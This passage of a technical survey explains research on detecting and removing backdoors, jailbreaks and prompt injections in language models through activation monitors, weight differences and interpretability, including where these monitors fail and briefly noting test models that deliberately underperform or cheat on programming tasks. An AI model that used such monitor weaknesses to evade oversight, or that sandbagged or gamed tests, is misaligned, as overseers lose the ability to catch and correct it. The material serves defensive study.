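Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that the residual stream changes smoothly from layer to layer in an ordinary run, while a hijacked run contains unusual jumps. The operator first runs the model on 200 harmless examples. The monitor then checks each new prompt before the model writes its first token:

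1. It calculates how the residual stream at the last token changes between neighbouring layers, δ_ℓ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ.
2. It compares each entry of δ_ℓ with the mean μ_ℓ and standard deviation σ_ℓ of that entry in the harmless examples. The layer's score is the length of the resulting vector, s_ℓ = ‖(δ_ℓ − μ_ℓ)/σ_ℓ‖.
3. It converts s_ℓ to z_ℓ, the number of standard deviations by which the score differs from that layer's usual score.
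4. It combines the layers into a single number, D = √((z − z̄)ᵀ P (z − z̄)). Here z̄ is the average of z in the harmless examples, and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which records how the layers' scores vary together.
5. If D is above a threshold, the software returns a safe standard reply instead of the model's answer.

Dividing by σ_ℓ makes the monitor more sensitive to entries that normally vary little. Suppose one entry changes by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another by 5, with a standard deviation of 2. If the first changes by 1.5, it is 0.5 above its average, which is five standard deviations. If the second changes by 7, it is 2 above its average, which is only one standard deviation.

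The matrix P makes the monitor sensitive to unusual combinations of scores. Suppose the scores of two layers normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are 2 standard deviations above average, D is about 2.1. If one is 2 standard deviations above average and the other is 2 below, D is about 8.9, even though neither score is unusual on its own.

For a model with 32 layers, the covariance matrix has 528 distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from 200 examples. Min and colleagues therefore use a standard correction, the Ledoit–Wolf method, which pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix without correlations.

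To set the threshold, they score each of the 200 harmless examples using a covariance matrix estimated from the other 199, then choose the value that 10% of the scores exceed. They therefore accept a false positive rate of about 10%.

### Results on backdoors, jailbreaks and injected instructions

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on four language models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They trained seven types of backdoor into each model, with two kinds of hidden behaviour, which makes 56 combinations.

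| Model | Triggered prompts missed, without the two excluded cases | Triggered prompts missed, all cases | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 15.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.7% | 0.7% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.2% | 9.4% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.3% | 6.8% | 15.7% |

In the two excluded cases, the monitor missed about 77% of the triggered prompts. Those models also showed the hidden behaviour on harmless prompts, so the normal range already included it. Similarly, a hash of an already damaged file can't reveal the existing damage. The exclusions are reasonable if the aim is to test backdoors that stay hidden, but an operator who receives a model from a stranger can't know in advance whether its backdoor does.

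The method also detected many jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training. It flagged 92% to 100% of prompts that used a well-known role-playing template, 62% to 100% of prompts that used milder role-play, and 66% to 99% of prompts that ended with a computer-generated string of odd characters.

Min and colleagues tested the monitor on prompt injection by inserting instructions into emails and programming questions. The monitor flagged every inserted text instruction and all code inserted into emails, where code looks out of place. When code was inserted into programming questions, the detection rate ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on the larger Qwen model.

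The monitor's false positive rate was 13% to 19% in the injection tests. It also needed harmless examples of the same kind as the prompts it would check, because a range recorded on general instructions didn't work for emails or code. If users started making new kinds of requests, the operator would have to record the range again.

The largest deviations appeared in early layers for jailbreaks, in middle layers for injected instructions, and mostly in later layers for backdoors, so the monitor combines data from all the layers. The monitor added less than 0.1% to the running time.

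### Odd text or a hijacked run?

Triggers and jailbreaks are often odd text, which might cause unusual activations even without hijacking the model. Min and colleagues tested part of this by giving the models harmful requests without a jailbreak. The monitor flagged 27% of them on Llama but 92% on the larger Qwen model. Its high detection rate for jailbreaks on Qwen may therefore reflect the harmful subject more than the attempt to manipulate the model.

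Wei, Fan and colleagues provide better evidence in *Not All Tokens Are Equal* (2026) that backdoors themselves cause jumps. They gave 250 pairs of inputs, one with a trigger and one without, to a backdoored model and to a clean model trained on the same harmless data. In the deeper layers, the trigger disturbed the layer-to-layer change much more in the backdoored model. Both models received identical inputs, so the oddness of the trigger can't explain the difference. These models process images as well as text, and the disturbance was mainly in the part of the input that contained the trigger.

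Some backdoors are also visible in the output. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ConfGuard*, noticed that a model trained to produce one fixed text gives its tokens extremely high probabilities. Ordinary writing has points where several next words are plausible, so the probability of the chosen token regularly drops. ConfGuard raises an alarm if more than ten tokens in a row each have a probability above 99%. In most tests, it detected nearly all the triggered answers and raised few false alarms. It doesn't need the model's activations, so a customer could use it if the provider reports token probabilities. But a backdoor that changes the tone of an answer, or makes the model comply with requests it should refuse, produces no fixed text for ConfGuard to detect.

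### Catching a model that uses the wrong rule

A model may also switch to a faulty way of reasoning without any odd text. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), from the research group EleutherAI, tested whether activations reveal this switch. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags runs whose internal computation differs from that of trusted runs, without knowing in advance what the problem is.

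Johnston and colleagues trained models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They built the detectors from a trusted set of easy questions with four of the Alice-type names, without any labelled examples of the faulty rule. They then tested the detectors on hard questions with 12 other names of each type.

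A detector could succeed just by recognising the names. In an earlier version of the test, every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob". Using more names made detection harder on almost every task, and much harder on many, so some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the name.

Johnston and colleagues measured performance by AUROC, the same measure as the AUC in the tests of remote providers, so guessing gives 0.5. "Online" detectors used only the trusted set, as a detector must to catch a problem the first time it occurs. "Offline" detectors could also use the unlabelled test runs, as an operator could when reviewing past records.

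The best offline detector averaged 0.936 on Mistral 7B and 0.791 on Llama 3.1 8B. It gives extra weight to directions in which the test runs vary more than the trusted ones. The best online detectors averaged 0.852 on Mistral and 0.762 on Llama. These averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows the average over all detectors:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
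| Squaring numbers | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| Judging a city's population | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Judging whether a text is positive | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On the population task, the best detector reached only 0.581 on Llama. Some other tasks also had low scores on Llama, but the model never learned to apply the faulty rule on those tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn the rule for population and for positive texts, so the detectors failed on those two tasks.

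The two sets of questions in the population task also differed by accident. The correct answer was "true" for all the easy questions with Alice-type names and for none of the hard ones. A detector that flags every departure from the trusted set could easily report this difference as a faulty rule.

Using several detectors together didn't solve the problem. Most detectors based on activations succeeded and failed on the same tasks, like replicas with a common-mode failure. The scores of two such methods had a correlation of 0.97, and those of another two had a correlation of 0.99. Detectors that estimated how changes inside the model would affect its answer were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with the others didn't improve the results.

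The detectors worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer, a case where comparing answers would reveal nothing. On those questions, the best offline detector scored 0.926 on Mistral, compared with 0.964 when the answers differed. Johnston and colleagues conclude that these methods may already be useful where mistakes do little harm, but aren't reliable enough where the stakes are high.

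### A thousand false alarms for each true one

Even a detector much better than these would be hard to use if hijacked requests are rare. Suppose one request in 100,000 is hijacked, and a monitor flags 99% of the hijacked requests and 1% of the healthy ones. Out of 10 million requests, 100 are hijacked and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags about 100,000 healthy requests, or about 1,000 false alarms for each hijacked request it catches. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how rare the anomalous runs are.

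With a false positive rate of 15%, roughly what Min and colleagues measured, the monitor would raise about 15,000 false alarms for each true one. It would also block about one in seven healthy requests.

A monitor would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 to raise only one false alarm per true alarm. Two hundred harmless examples are too few to establish that. Even with no false alarms, it would take about 300,000 harmless examples to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000.

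False alarms make up a much smaller share of alarms when a service is under heavy attack. If one request in 100 is hijacked, the same monitor, with 99% detection and a 1% false positive rate, raises about one false alarm for each true one.

AEGIS, ByteDance's monitor for hardware errors, can tolerate false alarms because each one leads only to a short replay that determines whether an error occurred. Replaying a hijacked run would produce the same result, so an alarm needs a different check, such as a human reviewer or another monitor. If a second monitor had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, requiring both to raise an alarm would reduce the number of false alarms for each true one from about 1,000 to about 10. The correlations that Johnston and colleagues found suggest that combining two monitors based on activations would help much less.

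### Monitoring what fine-tuning changed

Many published models are fine-tuned versions of a public base model. If the base model is clean, any backdoor must come from the changes to its weights, so an operator may be able to narrow the search to those changes. Comparing hashes would not reveal a backdoor, because harmless fine-tuning changes the weights too.

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weights from those of the fine-tuned model, ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base. They do this for the two matrices in each layer that write to the residual stream, then split each difference into simple parts:

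ΔW = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

In each part, vᵢ is a pattern in the matrix's input, uᵢ is the direction that the change adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The method keeps the 20 strongest directions uᵢ from each matrix, or 1,280 in total for a model with 32 layers.

While the model runs, the software computes the cosine between each token's activations and each direction, which measures how closely they align. It records the lowest and highest values in ordinary traffic and flags any request that produces a value outside this range. For example, if the cosine has always been between −0.1 and 0.2, a value of 0.6 raises an alarm.

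Zhong and Raghunathan tested this on nine groups of backdoored models that complied with harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight groups, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered runs, with a false positive rate below 1%. In the ninth, it flagged only 67%. They think this trigger was harder to detect because it included "2024" and "OpenAI", which also appeared in the ordinary traffic used to set the range. The monitor did much better with other trigger words.

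The false positive rate should fall as the monitor processes more traffic. If ordinary requests don't change in character over time, the nth request has at most about a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n, which is about 0.26% for 1,280 directions and a million requests. Guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 this way would take about 256 million requests, although the actual rate may be lower than the bound.

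After each alarm, the monitor widens the range to include the new value, so a similar request may not trigger an alarm next time. Operators therefore have to investigate an alarm when it first occurs.

### Building a model that lacks the hidden behaviour

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, build a reference model for cases where there is no public base model to subtract. They train a public model, which they assume to be clean, to reproduce the suspicious model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. These prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference model learns the ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.

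An auditor then gives both models a large, varied set of prompts and compares their activations in every layer:

score(x) = Σ_ℓ (1 − cos(h_ℓ,reference(x), h_ℓ,suspect(x)))

This resembles BitFlipScope's comparison with a clean copy, except that the auditor has to make the reference.

One test model had a backdoor that made it quote the villain Voldemort when a prompt expressed obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts, which an AI model had written without being told about any backdoor. A group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and one about obsession with another fictional world scored 2.7 above. Neither group contained the trigger, but together they would give an auditor a good idea of where to look.

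Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models. In every one, prompts with the actual trigger scored 7 to 205 standard deviations above normal. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, so the ranking of the 518 groups is a fairer test. On a scale where 1 means that all the relevant groups are at the top, the rankings for the backdoored models scored 0.40 to 0.85, while random orders averaged about 0.2 to 0.3.

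The method also worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on tests, with a ranking score of 0.87. For a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the method ranked the one relevant group first. However, almost all of that model's later training was on graded tasks, so the group might have stood out even without the cheating. The results were weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models, and for one of them, neither of the two relevant groups was in the top ten.

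The Harry Potter backdoor suits this method because its trigger has a meaning, so related prompts also score high. A trigger made of random characters has no related prompts, so an auditor would be unlikely to find it this way. The comparison also picks up innocent differences. Two models with separate safety training may refuse harmful requests differently, which raises those prompts' scores even if nobody has tampered with either model.

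### Finding the backdoor or just the fine-tuning

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compare weight-based, activation-based and output-based methods on the same backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. They convert each method's result into a ranked list of words and check how high a word describing the hidden behaviour appears. If a model brings up whales whenever the trigger is present, a good method should put "whale" near the top.

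For that model, comparing the output probabilities on ordinary text ranked a whale-related word first out of about 72,000. The weight difference ranked one 28th, and the activation difference ranked one 131st. The results depend on how the software translates a direction inside the model into words. The simplest translation ignores the remaining layers. A better one estimates how those layers would transform the direction, and with it the weight difference also ranked a whale-related word first. This combination was the best method overall, ranking a suitable word in the top ten in 11 of 12 tests.

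Petrowitsch and colleagues call this a yardstick rather than a detector, because a real auditor wouldn't know which word to look for. They also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same prompts and triggers but only normal answers. If a method gives the same result for the control, it is detecting the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor.

Comparison with the controls showed that one apparent success was a mistake. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "illegal" and "sorry" ranked high in the weight difference. In one version of the test, they ranked just as high for the control, which had no backdoor but had also learned from examples of refusals. The whale results are more convincing, because no whale-related word ranked high for any of the whale controls.

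Attackers who adapt to a monitor can weaken it, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood all the attempts they tested.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical test. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to make the model approve any application by changing small details, such as the last digits of the requested amount.

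Their first theorem covers a bank that can only give the model inputs and see its answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on this assumption. If it holds, any training method has a backdoored version for which no efficient test can find even one input that the backdoored and original models treat differently. In the proof, the backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, which a tester has practically no chance of producing without the secret key.

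The second theorem is stronger, because the bank may also examine all the weights and the training data. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. For every efficient test T, the difference

|Pr[T(h) = "backdoor"] − Pr[T(h̃) = "backdoor"]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any power of the model's size. A test that flagged half the backdoored models would therefore also flag about half the clean ones.

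This theorem applies to a much narrower class of models, those with a single hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts only the weights that combine the layer's outputs. The proof for one such design assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which is also the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The proof for another design relies on a different hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor could survive the training of ordinary neural networks, which gradually adjusts all the weights. The theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable, but it rules out a detection method that would work for every kind of model.

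The company in the second theorem follows the agreed training method exactly, using the agreed data. It tampers only with the random numbers that set the initial weights. A proof that the training ran correctly would therefore pass verification, unless someone also checked where the random numbers came from.

Both theorems concern someone who examines the model but hasn't seen the trigger. They don't settle whether a monitor could detect something unusual when a triggered input arrives. In the second construction, the secret key is the difference between a triggered input and the original, so anyone with one such pair could compute the key.

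Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that a common type of backdoor, installed only by adding labelled examples to the training data, can't hide its trigger rule as well as these can. Training has to learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with the same number of examples, labelled as triggered or not, can run the same training and learn the rule with no larger error than the attacker's model has. The defender must already have examples of the trigger, for instance from an attack, so the result doesn't provide a way to discover that a model has a backdoor in the first place.

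### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, ask whether a defender can remove a backdoor without detecting it, just as washing your hands removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there were none.

One example is a program that adds numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits, but returns wrong results for a random 15% of inputs. To calculate 20 + 30, we choose a random number, say 47, and run the program on 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. If it works correctly, it returns 67 and 83. We then run it on 67 + 83 and get 50. Each of the three results has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the final result is wrong at most 45% of the time. The more times we repeat this with new random numbers, the less likely the most common result is to be wrong. An error planted at 20 + 30 does almost no harm, because the program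 rarely receives that input.

Unlike a vote between replicas, this works with a single faulty program, because each repetition uses different questions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove similar results for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain yes-or-no rules such as short decision trees. They assume nothing about the model itself, which may come from an attacker. But the method requires a way to work out the answer to one question from the answers to random others, and nobody knows how to do this for requests such as summarising an email.

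Wei and colleagues propose a practical method that lacks such a proof. They retrain every model they receive, backdoored or not, so that its activations change smoothly from layer to layer, even under the worst input disturbance the software can find. Retraining takes only 100 clean examples. In 36 tests on models that process images and text, it reduced the average success rate of triggered attacks from 98.6% to 1.1%, and the models did their ordinary tasks nearly as well as before.

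Both approaches mask a fault without detecting it, so the operator gets a safer model but no evidence that a backdoor existed. A company that planted one could keep supplying models to others.

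## Can a learned fault be traced to a part of the network?

A model can also give wrong answers because of something it learned in training. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) examines a case where Llama-3.1-8B compares 9.8 and 9.11 correctly in one prompt format and wrongly in another. The hardware works and nobody has altered the weights. First-divergence search and BitFlipScope's comparison with a clean copy can't be used here because there is no correct version of the model to compare against. Anomaly scores might flag the run, but they don't show which part of the network caused the mistake.

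Programmers often have the same problem with ordinary software. They have no correct version of the program, but they do have tests, some passing and some failing.

### Counting passes and failures

Spectrum-based fault localization ranks the parts of a program by how often they run in failing and passing tests. One common score, called Ochiai, is

score = F / √((F + F₀)(F + P)).

For a given line of code, F is the number of failing tests in which it runs, F₀ is the number of failing tests in which it doesn't, and P is the number of passing tests in which it runs. Suppose four tests fail and six pass:

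| Line | Runs in failing tests | Runs in passing tests | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 4/√(4·5) = 0.89 |
| B | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 4/√(4·10) = 0.63 |
| C | 1 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 1/√(4·4) = 0.25 |

The programmer would look at line A first. The score measures only correlation, though, so a line that prints an error message after every failure would get a perfect score of 1 even if it worked correctly.

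In *DeepFault*, Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) applied this method to neurons. Unlike a line of code, which either runs or doesn't, a neuron always produces a number, so they counted a neuron as active if its output was above a threshold. They tested the method on six small networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in photos.

Nobody knew which neurons in these networks were faulty, so the test was indirect. The software took images that a network classified correctly and changed them slightly to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. In one digit network, targeting the ten most suspicious neurons reduced accuracy to 20–23%, depending on the score used, compared with 75% for ten random neurons. On the photo networks, one of the three scores did no better than choosing neurons at random.

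This shows that the suspicious neurons can cause mistakes, but they may not have caused the original ones. Eniser and colleagues also saw little value in finding a single defective neuron, because each decision combines the outputs of many.

Later researchers looked for larger faulty parts. *ArchRepair* (2021) describes DeepFault as an early attempt and repairs whole blocks of a network instead. Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee (2023), in *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks*, ranked pathways of neurons through several layers. In the same kind of test, their best version had a fault detection rate of 96.75%, compared with 89.90% for DeepFault. They criticise DeepFault's activation threshold as arbitrary, although their own method also needs one, set at zero. They also point out that a wrong classification doesn't necessarily mean a bug, since no network can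 guarantee perfect accuracy.

Tests with known faults have been less encouraging. Humbatova, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, compared debugging tools on faults from real bug reports and on networks they had deliberately made faulty. The best average recall was 0.31 and the best precision was 0.23, so the tools missed most of the faults and most of their suggestions were wrong. These scores are based on only one accepted answer for each fault, which may be too strict if a fault can be fixed in several ways.

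### Replacing one activation

Activation patching tests cause and effect more directly. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which should lead to "Paris" and "Rome". It takes three runs:

1. The software runs the Eiffel Tower prompt and saves the activations.
2. It runs the Colosseum prompt normally.
3. It runs the Colosseum prompt again, but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the saved activation from the first run.

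If the answer moves towards "Paris", the replaced activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. Suppose the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" is 4 in the first run and −4 in the second. If it is 2 in the third run, the patch has moved the output 75% of the way from −4 to 4. Researchers repeat this for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

This resembles replacing a suspect machine with a healthy one to see whether the problem goes away. But the healthy machine does the same job on the same input, whereas the replacement activation comes from a different prompt and may differ in other ways. For instance, an engineer studying the 9.11 mistake could take activations from the format in which the model answers correctly, but these would also contain information about the format.

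A successful patch may also be far from the original fault. Suppose ten machines work in sequence and the third makes a mistake. Replacing the seventh machine's output with the correct value repairs the final result, even though that machine is working correctly. *Weight Patching* (2026) notes that activation patching is useful for finding where a signal takes effect, and proposes patching weights to find its source.

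Testing every component separately takes many runs, so researchers often use gradients to estimate each patch's effect. According to *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026), this shortcut has known weaknesses, including effects that cancel out and a bias caused by the softmax.

The result can also depend on the search settings. Researchers often look for a circuit, a set of components and connections that together perform a task. When *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) changed two settings in one search on a Llama model, the new circuit and the typical one shared only 8.6% of their combined connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a method that gives more consistent circuits when the test data change, but that doesn't show which settings are right.

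### Does the location predict where an edit will work?

If researchers have found the right location, changing it should change the behaviour, so many studies treat a successful edit as confirmation. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) argues that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary or the best place to edit.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this on Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads (units that each do part of the attention calculation). They chose the 16 heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. A simple correction to these heads made the model more truthful, but the same kind of correction to 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This looked like good evidence that the chosen heads controlled truthfulness.

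But when Wang and Veitch trained the best correction they could find for each set of heads, the random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones, and both worked about as well as training the whole model. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own. None of the five was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

The best place to edit also depends on the editing method. In tests with invented facts, *Behemoth* (2026) found that activation patching identified the layers where ROME, a method for editing facts, worked best. But with ordinary fine-tuning, editing the last layers better preserved the model's other knowledge.

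None of these studies established for certain where the model stored the information. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) solved this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models on personal details of 1,200 fictional people, divided into six groups. Training on a group's details could change only the 5% of eligible weights randomly assigned to that group.

They then used three existing methods to make the models forget some of the people, and checked which weights had changed. They used AUC to measure how well the changes distinguished the weights holding the information from the others. In a model with 1 billion weights that had to forget email addresses, the best of the three methods had an AUC of 0.515, barely better than guessing. It still removed the addresses from the model's answers almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights,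 which had an AUC of 0.915.

After further training on other people's details, the model recalled fewer of the deleted addresses if the edit had targeted the correct weights. For phone numbers and driver's licences, the best existing method prevented recall just as well. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the information over individual weights at random, which may make it harder to find than information a model learns naturally, so the low scores may overstate the problem.

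A correct location can also become wrong as the network is trained further. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked the circuits of two language models during fine-tuning in *Navigating by Old Maps* and found that the important components changed, especially in attention. An engineer who identifies the important components before fine-tuning and freezes the rest may therefore freeze some that would have become important.

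### Neurons without clear boundaries

Engineers can usually say what each machine in a distributed system should do, but a neuron often takes part in representing several unrelated things.

One reason a learned fault is hard to trace to a single neuron is that a network can represent more features than it has neurons. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with two neurons and three colours, where red is (1, 0), green is about (−0.5, 0.87) and blue is about (−0.5, −0.87). Neither neuron represents just one colour. If the first neuron fails and sends 0, red becomes (0, 0) and disappears, while green and blue become weaker.

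Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Failure by Interference*, found a similar problem in how CodeLlama-7B, a model that writes code, chooses the number of closing brackets. One neuron promotes a single bracket when its activation is negative and both three and four brackets when it is positive, so a positive activation supports the right answer and a wrong one at the same time. Ranking neurons by whether they are active in failing runs would miss this, because the neuron is active in successful runs too. In the 9.11 case, one of the neurons also had nearly the same activation in both prompt formats.

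Such sharing seems to be common. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compared the most active 30% of neurons in GPT-2 for two classes of film reviews and found an overlap of more than 60%. Some of this overlap may come from shared words, since *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that many shared neurons respond to the form of a word, such as "bank", whichever meaning it has. These neurons are still hard to assign to one meaning.

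A whole model can also depend on a few neurons. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a model with 72 billion weights that stopped working when researchers switched off three of its more than 1.1 billion neurons. Because every ability failed at once, much as a broken power supply stops every machine connected to it, finding these neurons doesn't help to trace a particular wrong answer.

One approach is to look for learned features instead of neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds these features by rewriting activations as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. In the colour example, it would ideally find the three colour directions. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these features have much clearer meanings than neurons, but that sharing remains a problem in the most advanced models.

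Less sharing seems to make repairs safer. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) applied three forgetting methods to different models using the same data. The models whose knowledge was less intertwined kept more of what they were supposed to retain.

### Removing a part can understate its role

Engineers can test a machine's importance by switching it off, unless a spare takes over. Parts of a language model can also compensate for each other. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation in models of several families and sizes. It was usually incomplete, varied between prompts and sometimes overcorrected.

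Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts were already counteracting the failed part before it failed, rather than switching on afterward. Suppose one component adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later component responds by subtracting 1, for a net gain of 3. If an engineer removes the first component, the later one stops subtracting, so the score falls by 3 instead of 4.

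To test this, they changed the strength of the signal gradually while four language models judged whether statements were true. They describe a later component's contribution as

E(λ) = own + γλ.

Here λ is 1 in a normal run, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it is reversed. "Own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the signal, and γ measures how the component responds to it. With own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5, the contribution is −1 in a normal run, 0.5 without the signal and 2 with the signal reversed. Someone who compared only the first two values might think the failure had switched the component from opposing the answer to supporting it.

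Of the 81 components Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, 52 by opposing it and 16 by reinforcing it. Straight lines fitted to the contributions at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths well. But they had selected components whose weights were linked to words about truth and falsehood, so these proportions may not hold for the rest of the network.

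Not every function has an obvious backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a circuit that represents whether something is alive, then searched again with the same method. It found no strong, compact replacement, though a more spread-out one could still exist.

### Several parts can each be enough

Even a complete circuit may be only one of several that can perform a task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where it should prefer "Mary" to "John". They found one circuit, then searched for a second while penalising reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Each got every test sentence right with all other connections switched off.

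The second circuit can do the task alone, but unlike a replica, it doesn't take over when the first one is missing. When the researchers removed the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the same as guessing, even though 93% of the second circuit's connections were still there. The search could also choose among more than 30,000 connections, so it may have found combinations that can do the task but aren't how the full model normally does it.

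Individual neurons can have close substitutes too. *H-Neurons* (2025) reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to detect when it is making something up. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B on three sets of questions. The selected neurons again helped to detect invented answers, with an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.97. But the activations of 19 of the 22 selected neurons closely tracked those of at least one unselected neuron, and a different selection method picked at most a quarter of the original neurons.

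Switching off the selected neurons also had little effect. On one set of questions, it reduced accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers reduced it to 48.2%. The selected neurons may therefore help detect the fault without being where it lies.

Some behaviours depend heavily on very few neurons. Ahmad and colleagues found that a single neuron in Llama-3-8B accounted for 53% of the model's ability to separate true statements from false ones, so even this neuron wasn't solely responsible.

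A fault can sometimes be repaired without finding the faulty part. In the bracket task, Rai and colleagues found one attention head in CodeLlama-7B that was almost always right, while the whole model was right 96% of the time. They concluded that many unreliable components were outweighing a few reliable ones. Suppose the reliable components add 6 to the right answer's score and the unreliable ones add 8 to a wrong answer's score. Doubling the reliable contribution to 12 corrects the mistake without changing the unreliable components. Strengthening the reliable components in this way raised the accuracy of some models on the hardest version of the task from 0% to about 100%.

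### Changing several parts together

If either of two components is enough to produce an output, removing them one at a time will make both look unimportant. Let a and b be 1 when the components work and 0 when they don't, and let the output be a + b − ab, which is 1 if either component works and 0 if neither does. Removing one component leaves the output at 1, so both must be removed to show that the output depends on them.

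Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, calculated how much researchers can miss by patching components separately. They model the output as a cubic polynomial, which has 10 coefficients for two components. If the connection between the components is linear, separate patches provide only 7 independent constraints, which leaves 30% of the polynomial's degrees of freedom undetermined. For five components, there are 56 coefficients and 16 constraints, which leaves 71% undetermined.

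In 185 runs on three real language models, however, patching the components separately always provided some information about every term, though often very little. In 171 of those runs, patching both together made the predicted interaction more than ten times as visible, measured by its mean square.

An interaction that is hard to detect may still be small. In a well-known GPT-2 circuit, Kadu and colleagues changed one attention head and measured how much this changed the effect of a later head. In the median run, the effect changed by only 2.62% of its usual size, so measuring the heads separately would have given a good estimate in this case. They consider this result exploratory.

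Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. A model with 1,024 attention heads has 523,776 pairs of heads, and far more groups of three. Grouping components into larger circuits leaves fewer combinations to test, but the circuits may not be unique. Circuits built from learned features might avoid this problem, but *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes this as an open question.

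## Can several models outvote a faulty one?

A system can tolerate a learned fault in one model if other models outvote that model, even if nobody finds the faulty part. Copies of the same model would repeat the mistake, so deVadoss and Artzt propose combining models with different designs and training data, ideally from different companies. They describe how to build such a system but report no experiments.

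In this design, 3f + 1 models receive the same input so that the system can tolerate f faulty ones. With four models, the system acts only if at least three agree. Either a separate program counts the votes, or the models run a Byzantine consensus protocol. In the protocol, one model proposes an answer, and the others exchange messages to confirm that enough of them accept it. If they reject it, another model proposes an answer.

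One of their examples is a self-driving car with five decision modules. Four of them classify an object on the road as a plastic bag, while the fifth misclassifies it as a person and votes to brake. The majority vote correctly keeps the car moving, but it would also do so if the object were a person and only the fifth module had classified it correctly.

### Three models or four?

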